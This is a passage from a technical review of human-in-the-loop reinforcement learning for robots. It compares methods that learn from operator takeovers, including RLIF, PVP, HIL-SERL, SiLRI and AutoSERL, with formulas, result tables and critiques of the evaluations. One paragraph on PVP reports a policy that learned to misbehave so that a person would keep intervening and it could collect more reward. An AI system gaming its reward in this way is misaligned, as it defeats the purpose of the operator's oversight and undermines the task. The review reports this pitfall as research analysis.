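Here a is the movement that the arm made, whoever chose it, and a′ is the policy's own choice in the next state. The operator's slide gets a high value only if the critic estimates that it leads towards a reward. If the slide was clumsy, the robot can learn a better movement. The method therefore learns from a takeover without assuming that the person was right, but it needs a separate reward to judge the result.

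Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, removed the need for a task reward by learning from the timing of the takeover:

r = −1 for the step just before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

One example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close. With a penalty of −1 for the takeover and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the step just before the takeover has a return of −1, and a step ten earlier has a return of about −0.90. Training therefore discourages the whole approach to the danger. The person only has to recognise a mistake, which is often easier than correcting it well.

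RLIF depends on people taking over more often when the policy does something bad. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested it in a simulated walking task with an artificial overseer that scored only about 20 when it controlled the walker itself, where 100 represents expert performance. RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger 12. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19. This is good evidence that RLIF learned from the timing of the takeovers, but the test favoured RLIF because the overseer, though bad at controlling the walker, judged it with a separate, more accurate value function. Results worsened when the researchers made that value function less accurate.

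Their theory makes the same distinction between judging and acting. If V* is the value of the best possible policy, the learned policy falls short of it by at most

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

V_expert is the value of the person's own control, and V_judge is the value of the policy they have in mind when deciding whether to take over. δ is how much worse the robot's action must be than the person's to prompt a takeover, and ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from the person's or the judge's. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only V* − V_expert. RLIF therefore has the stronger guarantee if people judge better than they act and their takeovers follow this model.

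In trials with a human operator, a real arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. However, RLIF's reward does not measure whether the robot finishes the task. A robot that stands still gets a reward of 0, the same as one that works perfectly, until the operator takes over. The operator therefore has to treat stalling as a mistake too.

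Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, wrote the person's preference directly into the critic. During a takeover, their method (PVP for short) records both the person's action and the one that the policy would have taken, and trains the critic to reduce

[Q(s, a_human) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_agent) + 1]²

This pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. A second term spreads these values to the rest of the robot's experience, using the ordinary critic update without a reward:

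[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

Setting the values of actions directly avoids two problems with using rewards. When Peng, Mo and colleagues rewarded each human action with +1, the policy learned nothing useful, because it could collect the most reward by misbehaving so that the person stayed at the controls. They also couldn't give the overridden action an ordinary reward of −1, since the robot never carried it out and nobody knows which state would have followed. When the values are set directly, the agent can only provoke a takeover by choosing an action that the person overrides, and training pushes the value of that action towards −1.

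Their policy trained in a driving simulator for 40,000 steps, with a person controlling the car for about 14,600 of them. It crashed about 77 times during training, then reached its destination on 86% of test drives on new roads. TD3, a standard off-policy method that received the task reward, crashed about 1,740 times over a million training steps and reached its destination on 70% of test drives. HG-DAgger reached its destination on only 4.5%, even with more human data. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run and repeated the human experiments less often than the automated ones, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference in crashes is very large.

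The person at the controls also affected which algorithm worked. Operators found it tiring to supervise agents whose actions varied randomly, because the car jittered and swerved without warning. In another driving simulator, adding this randomness cut the success rate from 73% to 20%. The rate also fell, to 33%, when the researchers stopped drawing equal numbers of examples from the human and robot data. Skills such as pulling away at the start of a drive are used only briefly, and the policy lost them when the robot's data far outnumbered the person's demonstrations.

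### From driving simulators to mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP for a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the critic's losses and adds imitation to the policy's loss:

policy loss = −Q(s, a) − log π(a_human | s)

Here, a is the policy's own action. The second term is an imitation term that applies only during takeovers and makes the person's action more likely. It gives the policy a direct target while the critic is still unreliable.

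Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from colour and depth images. The researchers compared its policy with a cloned policy trained on the same amount of human data, running 20 trials of each.

| Corridor task | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
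| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

Both robots also learned to follow a person. During the tests, the person sometimes set off sideways, which nobody had done in training. The four-legged robot kept up in all 20 trials with PVP4Real and in none with cloning. The cloned policy couldn't recover after losing sight of the person because its training data included few examples of this. With PVP4Real, the operator had corrected the policy in such situations.

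These trials are useful evidence that takeovers can prepare a robot for unpredictable people. However, they compared PVP4Real only with plain cloning, not with HG-DAgger, which would also have collected corrections where the robot got into difficulty. The trials therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the critic and how much from better data. The researchers compared PVP4Real with other takeover methods only in a simulator, where a trained policy stood in for the person.

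### HIL-SERL step by step

The strongest reported results come from HIL-SERL. For each task, Luo and colleagues choose cameras and crop the images to the relevant area. They then train the reward classifier and record demonstrations, as they did for the USB cable. Next, the arm practises from randomly varied starting positions while an operator watches and can take control at any step with a 3D mouse.

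Takeovers get extra weight when they are stored in both replay buffers, because each buffer supplies half of every training batch. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 takeover steps, and the practice buffer holds 20,000 steps, including the same takeovers. Training then uses each takeover step about 7.7 times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

The operator intervenes often at first, to show ways to solve the task from various positions, and less as the policy improves. The takeovers also get shorter, and by the end of training the operator no longer needs to step in. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

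They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task by hand, because this makes the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training. The likely reason is that the training data then show success following from states in which the robot itself would fail. If the operator always takes over 5 cm from the slot and completes the insertion in 50 steps, success is worth about 0.61 from that position with γ = 0.99. If the robot could finish from there only one time in ten, the correct value would be about 0.06. The critic's update uses the policy's next action, which should prevent this mistake, but an untrained network may assign nearly the same value to the policy's action as to the operator's. A brief correction lets the robot try the rest of the task itself, and the critic learns from the result.

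The finished policies succeeded in every evaluation trial. For the twelve individual tasks, that means 100 out of 100 each, while imitation averaged 49.7%. These are some of the results:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Fitting a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 → 4.2 |
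| Mounting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| Threading a timing belt over pulleys with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 → 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 → 3.8 |

Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took 6 because two arms had to handle a flexible belt and a tensioner at the same time. The robot also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts by running three policies in sequence. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after a hundred successes in a row, and about 26% after ten.

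For most tasks, the researchers trained the imitation policy with HG-DAgger, using as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of takeovers, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether reinforcement learning gains more from the same human effort. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where taking over mid-movement was impractical or undesirable, they instead used behavior cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. HIL-SERL also used no live corrections on the Jenga task.

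Corrections were essential for some tasks and unnecessary for others. Luo and colleagues tested three tasks without demonstrations or corrections, and the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 100% of the time at flipping, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at mounting the dashboard panel. Flipping is largely one planned movement, whereas insertion and assembly require constant adjustment based on sight and touch.

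Luo and colleagues also mapped where the arm went while learning to insert the memory card. Its positions gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, because the critic had learned which movements led to success from the surrounding positions. Under HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more scattered. A robot that has practised throughout the funnel can recover from small errors that never appear in a clean demonstration.

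### Disturbances during a task

To test whether the policies could cope with surprises, people interfered while the robots worked. They moved the motherboard during the insertion of the memory card, bent and shifted the timing belt, and forced the grippers open during the handover and the dashboard task. In the examples shown, the robots followed the moving slot, adjusted to the belt and picked up the objects again. When someone knocked the USB connector into a bad position in the gripper, the robot let go and took a better grip.

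Luo and colleagues attribute these recoveries to practice, since the robot had experienced poor grasps and learned their consequences. Its ability to track a moving slot also came from the choice to give the policy the arm's position relative to where the attempt began. That starting point varies, so moving the target gives the policy much the same input as a different start would.

The researchers presented these tests as videos without success rates, which show that the policies can recover but not how often. The training conditions were also narrow. The memory card's starting position varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction and 6 degrees of rotation, and the handover task had no such variation. The researchers say they didn't test the method in unstructured environments. A policy trained this way may recover from a push on the bench where it was trained and still fail under different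 lighting or with a different connector.

### Why HIL-SERL scores lower in later comparisons

Other researchers now use HIL-SERL as a baseline, and their results for it vary widely. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, found that it reached 100% success on a USB task like the original one, but took about five hours instead of two and a half. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how long HIL-SERL and a system with automatic interventions took to reach 100% success on six tasks. The automatic system was at least as fast on five of them and slower on the sixth.

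*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results with HIL-SERL on a different make of robot arm. The researchers gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and tested each final policy in 60 attempts per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
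| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Here even HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task, the reverse of the original finding. HIL-SERL also scored low on the hardest task in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), an assembly, reaching 10% after 140 minutes, while the paper's own method reached 62.5% in 122 minutes.

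Training time explains part of the gap. *Res-HIL* (2026) initially compared methods within a fixed training budget, and HIL-SERL scored 90%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% on the five tasks. With more training, the first three scores rose to 100%, 94% and 84%, but HIL-SERL still scored 0% on the two cable tasks. The 84% is partly due to a strict definition of success, which counted an insertion as a failure unless the prescribed edge went in first.

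Some competing methods also started from a trained policy. Res-HIL's had learned from demonstrations, and in one cable task it succeeded 70% of the time before any reinforcement learning. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) likewise learns adjustments to an existing policy, and attributes HIL-SERL's weaker results to having to learn the whole movement in the same time. These comparisons are fair for someone who already has a good policy to improve, but they are weaker evidence of which method makes better use of a takeover.

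Papers also differ in how they count successes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if nobody helped, and notes that earlier work counted successes regardless of intervention. This difference can greatly change scores during training. It probably explains little of the gap in final scores, because the operators in the original HIL-SERL experiments had stopped intervening by the end of training.

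HIL-SERL may also learn too slowly from takeovers. Wang and Wang argue that its critic gives an operator's good movement little credit if the policy would still fail from the next state, even when the operator went on to succeed. Their own critic learns from the return that followed in the recorded attempt, and their system reached 99% on the USB task in 30 minutes. But they also changed how the policy learns and had it choose several movements at a time, and they have not yet run experiments to separate the effects of these changes. In their simulated tests, they measured training time from the first saved checkpoint for the other methods but used the full recorded training time for HIL-SERL, which makes the difference look larger.

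*ReF-HIL* reports more direct signs of undervaluation. It compares the return from each step of a successful cable-routing attempt with the values that two critics assigned after five minutes of training. A critic with extra guidance from successful human data was off by 0.136 on average, while one without it was off by 0.648, mostly because it greatly undervalued the early steps. Removing the guidance also cut final success on this task from 95% to 46.7%. Both critics belonged to versions of ReF-HIL, so this is indirect evidence about HIL-SERL, but any critic that has to carry a single reward back through a long task could plausibly have the same problem. *HiFun* (2026) describes a related difficulty with robot hands. Even when the fingers already have a suitable skill, the robot has to work out whether success depended on positioning the arm or on when it used the skill.

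The critic can undervalue some states even when long takeovers inflate its values for others. An inexperienced critic may be too optimistic about states near the goal, where it has seen the operator succeed many times, and too pessimistic about states far from it. The balance would then depend on when operators step in and how soon they hand back control. Luo and colleagues had learned to judge this timing on their own system, and had chosen cameras, image crops and attempt lengths for each task. A team that adapts the public code to another robot has to rediscover much of this.

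That problem also affects the original comparison, since Luo and colleagues ran HG-DAgger themselves and probably knew their own method better. The original scores are good evidence of what HIL-SERL can do with enough time, a carefully prepared task and a practised operator, but a new user shouldn't expect 100% after an hour or two. A fairer comparison would have the same operators train each method until it stopped improving, without knowing which method was running.

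## When human corrections are wrong, inconsistent or scarce

An algorithm that learns from human takeovers depends on the operator, who may correct the robot badly or miss the moment when it needs help. Even a good operator handles some parts of a task better than others. In one experiment in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a robot had to hang a Chinese knot, a decorative loop of cord, on a small hook. Across 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely where the task demanded precision. The success rate of HG-DAgger, which imitates every takeover, fell to 40% as imperfect corrections accumulated.

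Corrections can also make a working policy worse. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that plugged in a phone charger in 90% of trials. After they trained it with DAgger on 90 episodes of robot practice and human corrections, it succeeded in 63%.

### Imitating people only where they are consistent

SiLRI, the algorithm that *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* introduced in December 2025, treats variation in people's actions as a sign of unreliability. It fits a model to the operator's demonstrations and takeovers. For each state s, the model predicts the average human action β(s) and the standard deviation σ(s), which measures how widely those actions spread. The algorithm then looks for a policy that solves

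maximise J(π) subject to ‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ·σ(s) in every state s

J(π) is the expected return, the double bars denote the distance between two actions, and κ sets how strict the limit is. The policy must therefore keep its actions close to the person's where people agree, but can choose actions for their reward where people disagree.

Training cannot enforce a separate limit in every possible state, so SiLRI turns the limit into a penalty. The weight of the penalty, λ(s), is known as a Lagrange multiplier, and a separate network computes it for each state:

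policy loss = [−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

In practice, λ(s) rises while the squared distance exceeds κ·σ(s) + 0.1 and falls otherwise. The researchers set κ to 6, the number of dimensions in which the hand can move and turn.

Suppose the squared distance between the robot's action and the average human one is 0.5. If the operator is consistent, with σ = 0.02, the limit is 6 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.22, so λ rises and training pushes the robot to imitate the operator more closely. If the operator is less consistent, with σ = 0.2, the limit is 1.3, so λ falls and the critic's estimates have more influence. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, as training moved from mostly imitation to mostly reinforcement learning.

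Training stays stable because the network that computes λ learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others, and the model of the operator updates only after every 50 new human actions. Without the slower learning, λ can grow out of control because it has no upper limit. If the operator model trained continuously on so little data, its predicted spread would shrink towards zero, and the operator would look more consistent than they are.

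The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with robot arms from two manufacturers. It reached about 90% success at opening the cabinet after 15 minutes of training, around 20 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL. They then tested the finished policies on four tasks, with 15 trials per method, and repeated the trials while someone moved the object at an awkward moment. The table shows success without and with this disturbance.

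| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 67% → 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 80% |

Even a perfect score in 15 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 18%. The set-up was also difficult for HIL-SERL because objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the hand could turn freely. HIL-SERL's critic needs experience across that whole space before it becomes useful, while imitation guides SiLRI from the start. The bin task supports this explanation. Without the imitation term, SiLRI took about 13 minutes longer to reach a similar result. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, it started as fast as the full method but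 declined when more poor corrections arrived.

Only one experiment varied the operator's skill. A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. Each operator trained SiLRI and HG-DAgger once. Towards the end of an hour, SiLRI averaged about 74% across the two operators and HG-DAgger about 63%. The gap between operators was much larger with HG-DAgger, but with only one run each, it could be due to chance rather than skill.

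SiLRI is also vulnerable to consistent human error, which these tests don't address. If an operator always approaches the slot at a bad angle, σ is small and the limit keeps the robot close to that angle. Conversely, if people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, σ is large even though both routes are good, and the average of the two leads into the obstacle.

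A single limit per state also treats the whole movement as equally reliable. Someone plugging in a charger may correct one joint of the robot's arm in the same way every time and another joint differently on each attempt. BEE therefore sets the limit separately for each dimension of the action. It builds on a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained robot policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. This model stays frozen and proposes an action, which a small network learns to adjust. Another network learns from takeovers how a person would correct each proposal and how much that correction varies. Training then aims to keep the following quantity below 0.3:

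ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the robot's adjusted action in dimension i, hᵢ is the predicted human version, σᵢ is the predicted spread of the corrections, and D is the number of dimensions. For the phone charger, Zhao and colleagues found that the spread varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints. Because the formula squares the spread, the same deviation can count about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the most variable one.

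Each method had 90 episodes on each of three real tasks and was tested in three rounds of 20 trials. On its own, the pretrained model never succeeded at hanging up a snack packet, and BEE raised its success rate to 85%. RLT, which uses the same frozen model but doesn't estimate how reliable each correction is, reached 22%. A version of BEE with one limit per state matched the full method on the phone charger task but did far worse on the snack packet, which is the most direct evidence for treating dimensions separately. SiLRI and HIL-SERL both scored 0% on the snack packet, but they had to learn a long task without the pretrained robot model, so those scores are weak evidence of how well they handle corrections.

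### Learning that one action was better than another

A correction can rightly warn of a mistake but still be a bad example to imitate. An operator who sees the robot's arm about to knock something over may simply pull it clear. This prevents the accident but doesn't advance the task, so a robot that imitates the correction learns to retreat.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one that the robot had proposed. Their method stores both and adds this term to the ordinary policy loss:

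g(s) · (‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖)

Here a is the current policy's action, so reducing the term moves the policy towards the person's choice and away from the rejected one. The gate g(s) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the lesson. In states where someone took over, its target is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a)]))

The gate's target is 0.5 when the critic rates both actions equally, and it falls as the critic comes to rate the robot's action above the person's. On states from the robot's own practice, training pushes the gate towards 0, so the person's influence fades where the robot now copes alone.

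Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball, and move a bag of sand. Their method, OHP-RL, and SiLRI both succeeded every time on the bell. OHP-RL succeeded 70% of the time on the ball and 68% on the sandbag, compared with 46% and 66% for SiLRI. They then repeated the sandbag training with cruder corrections, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger instead of back towards the right path. SiLRI's success rate dropped to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. This fits the idea that crude corrections do less harm when the robot learns from them as preferences than when it imitates them. OHP-RL still got worse because its loss also pulls the policy towards whatever the person did. The test of crude corrections covered only one task on one robot, and the paper doesn't report the number of trials.

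The critic may matter less to the gate than you would expect from the formula. On the bell task, a constant gate of 0.5 cut success to 76%. But a learned gate with a fixed target of 0.5 in takeover states still reached 100%, although each attempt took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4.

By the time someone takes over, the robot has often been going wrong for several steps. If the operator then rescues the attempt and the part goes in, HIL-SERL's critic can pass the reward back through the rescue to the bad movements before it. PACT, the algorithm in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, reduces this undeserved credit:

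1. Before training, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. After a rescued attempt, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where this estimate dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. The bad stretch runs from there until progress resumes or the person takes over.
3. For every step in that stretch, PACT lowers the critic's target by w · max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0), where s is the state at the takeover. The weight w grows from about 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end.

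For example, if the critic gives the robot's action a value of 0.7 and the person's action 0.5, the deduction grows from 0.01 to 0.2. If the critic already gives the person's action a higher value, there is no deduction. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

Across five tasks on one robot arm, the average success rate was 82.5% with PACT and 58.0% with HIL-SERL, and humans controlled 32.3% of steps with PACT, compared with 47.1% with HIL-SERL. In an insertion task, PACT reached 90% success after 30 minutes, but only 60% without the deductions.

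The researchers explain the gain by saying that HIL-SERL's critic is too optimistic about bad stretches, where it overestimated the recorded return by 0.02 to 0.11. However, PACT's critic underestimated that return by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger on four of the five tasks. PACT's lower estimates may be appropriate, because the recorded return includes a success the operator supplied, and the robot alone would probably have earned less.

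### Letting the critic choose

Wang and Wang treat rescued attempts in nearly the opposite way. Their critic learns from the recorded return, so every step before a successful rescue shares the credit, including the mistake that made the rescue necessary. They protect the policy from bad corrections with a rule called max-Q selective imitation:

a* = whichever of a_policy and a_stored has the higher Q

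policy loss = ‖π(s) − a*‖²

Here a_stored is an action that the replay buffer holds for state s, whether a person or the robot chose it. If the critic assigns 0.8 to the stored action and 0.6 to the policy's own action, the policy is trained to imitate the stored one. If the values are reversed, the training target is the policy's own action, so the policy doesn't change. A poor correction therefore has no effect on the policy as long as the critic scores it below the policy's own action. Under this rule, the policy can surpass the operator only if exploration happens to produce better actions, which then enter the buffer for it to imitate.

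This method produced the USB result described earlier, 99% success after 30 minutes. A version that chose single movements instead of short sequences took an hour to reach 96%. Besides omitting tests of each component, Wang and Wang don't say how many trials they ran on the real robot. The success rates of all six methods in that experiment, which range from 30% to 100%, are also identical to those in their simulated peg-insertion test. That would be a strange coincidence for two separate experiments, so the tenfold speed-up over HIL-SERL needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

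Choosing between these methods means deciding when to rely on the person and when to rely on the critic. SiLRI relies more on the person at first and more on the critic later, which makes sense because an untrained critic's estimates are almost useless. Max-Q imitation relies on the critic from the first update, and Wang and Wang average several critics to reduce early mistakes. No critic-based method can reliably reject a bad correction in a situation where the critic's estimates are wrong.

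### How much an operator's silence means

Operators also give information by leaving the robot alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model the decision to step in, so that a robot can learn from both the takeovers and the gaps between them. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_expected) − c)

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The action a_expected is what the person thinks the robot will do, because they have to decide whether to step in before seeing its next movement. The number c represents the effort of stepping in. People are therefore likely to take over when they expect the robot's action to be much worse than their own, and a robot that nobody interrupts is probably doing well enough.

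Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this with a robot arm that had to drop an octagonal block through a tight hole. The initial policy could not do the task, but it reached 80% success after four rounds of training, with three runs per round. The imitation methods they compared it with made little progress. In a study with 10 people, the model also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the same people's earlier rounds.

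The model keeps c constant, but real operators get tired. If the operator's action is better than the robot's by 2 and c is 1, the operator steps in 84% of the time. If fatigue raises c to 2, that falls to 50%, and the robot may treat the missing takeovers as approval. RLIF has a similar problem, because its reward when no one takes over is the same whether the operator was satisfied or looking elsewhere.

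Such lapses are well known in monitoring work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour, and many of the robots described here take longer than that to train. Even alert people take time to respond. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for COACH. In that time, a robot running at 30 steps per second, like those in the BEE experiments, would take 6 to 24 steps.

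People may also wait on purpose before taking control. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that an operator may first let the robot fail in a recoverable way, which their model ignores because it considers only the current state. The SiLRI researchers instructed operators to complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let serious errors run until time ran out, stepping in earlier only after seeing the same error twice in the same place. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* acknowledges that operators could not follow this procedure strictly while working. An algorithm that treats the timing of a takeover as evidence would need to account for which of these habits its operator has.

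There is less direct evidence on how fatigue affects robot training. Peng, Mo and colleagues found that people got tired of supervising a car that swerved at random. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* gives fatigue and uneven response times as reasons to automate the operator's job, but it measures neither, so it is unclear how much worse corrections become over a long session.

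### Letting the robot ask for help

In HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, the person decides when to step in, so they have to watch the agent constantly, including during long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Alternatively, the agent can ask for help. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) does this when a state seems unfamiliar or failure seems likely, and sets its thresholds to fit a limit on the person's time. In principle, this allows one person to supervise several robots.

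*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method that requests a correction when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It makes the request only if some of the feedback budget remains and a minimum time has passed since the last request.

Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on one simulated task, picking up a cube, with a program in place of the human helper. SPARQ succeeded every time with 0.66 requests per success, half as many as a robot that requested help at every opportunity. Without help, the success rate was 61%. But a robot that made requests at random also succeeded every time, with 0.63 requests per success, so on this task it didn't matter when the help came. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the robot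 observes only the cube's two coordinates, and they expect timing to matter more in harder tasks, which is plausible but untested.

Relying on requests for help also means relying on the agent to judge when it needs help. A robot that is confidently wrong won't ask, and one that waits for progress to stall may ask only after the damage is done. A person who was doing something else needs time to understand the situation, so the robot must be able to stop and wait safely, which is easier for an arm above a table than for a car in traffic.

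### Replacing the live supervisor

Some researchers have tried to remove the operator from training altogether. Their case is mainly about cost, since an hour of practice for the robot otherwise takes an hour of a skilled person's time. AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the operator with three rules based on a single recorded demonstration:

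- If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the current part of the recorded path, the system moves it back to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards.
- If the hand gets stuck near the target for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration in which it makes contact.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than 10 of these interventions, the system stops helping for good.

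The last rule matters because constant help can limit a policy's performance. When the researchers removed the rule from a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined.

In the comparison with HIL-SERL mentioned earlier, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the six tasks. It learned to hang a spoon on a hook in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but took 8 minutes to learn to insert a USB plug, compared with 6 for HIL-SERL. In one plug-insertion task, the trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. However, the starting positions did not vary in these six tests, and people still labelled every attempt as a success or failure. In a separate experiment that varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still learned better than the same algorithm without automatic interventions, but the interventions stayed on throughout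 training.

Harder tasks showed the limits of a single demonstration. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared AutoSERL with three other systems on a different robot arm. In one of AutoSERL's failures, the gripper closed without catching the ring it was supposed to move. AutoSERL returned the gripper to the recorded path and the robot carried on without the ring, because the rules check the gripper's position but cannot detect that it is empty.

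The other two automated systems learn when to help. UniIntervene hands control to a pretrained recovery policy when it detects a sustained fall in the estimated value of the robot's situation. UniIntervene++ keeps learning while the robot trains. It repeatedly chooses between leaving the policy in control, steering the hand back towards a demonstration, and running a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. It learns the value of each choice from the reward that follows, minus a penalty for using help. To test whether the policy still needs help, it regularly leaves the policy alone for a while, and it lengthens these periods when the policy does well.

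Lin and colleagues trained all four systems on five tasks, including USB insertion and towel folding, and tested each final policy in 60 trials per task.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

With UniIntervene++, people and software together controlled 56.04% of the training steps, slightly more than the operator did with HIL-SERL. The robot needed as much help as before, but nearly all of it came from software. That software also depends on preparation for each task. Without the program that plans from object positions, success fell to 0% on both tasks tested. Choosing between the three options at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. Most of the benefit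 therefore came from having good automatic help available, and less from learning when to use it.

The 0.77% also counts only the time a person spent steering. That is about 28 seconds per hour of training, but somebody has to watch for the whole hour to provide it. Lin and colleagues kept a human override as a safety measure, and people used it mainly early in training, when the policy could still get into unsafe states.

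A system with no live supervisor has nobody to step in when its guidance is wrong. AutoSERL avoids obstacles because the person who recorded the demonstration kept clear of them. If somebody later leaves a mug on the recorded path, the same guidance can push the arm into it. An operator can also notice when the reward is wrong. In the SiLRI experiments, the operator used a foot pedal to overrule the reward classifier, which was then retrained on the corrected labels. Without an operator, the robot would have kept learning from the classifier's mistakes.

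As automatic help improves, the job of a person kept only for emergencies becomes more like watching Mackworth's dial, with long periods of watching and very few events. The operator also gets little practice at the controls. Lin and colleagues did not test how quickly someone in that position would react.

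## Robots that keep learning after deployment

Most of the robots described so far learned one task on one bench. Developers of robots for homes and shops often start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy like the one BEE adjusted. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on several kinds of robot. The model can attempt jobs in rooms it has never seen, but it fails too often for people to leave it unsupervised.

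### Why a pretrained robot fails in a new place

Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models. In *π∗0.6* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, the company writes that it isn't hard to train a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to train one to succeed every time. This is partly because errors compound, as they do in behavioural cloning. Real places are also full of variations that nobody thought to demonstrate. For example, flattened cardboard boxes stick together, so a robot picks up two and has to put one back. A button-up shirt needs a different folding strategy from a towel, and different fabrics move differently in the gripper.

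A change in lighting can be enough to make a robot fail. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used HIL-SERL to train a small policy to push a piece of candy with a low-cost arm. The policy's success rate fell from 97% under the original lighting to 37% after a slight change, 10% of the way along the paper's scale.

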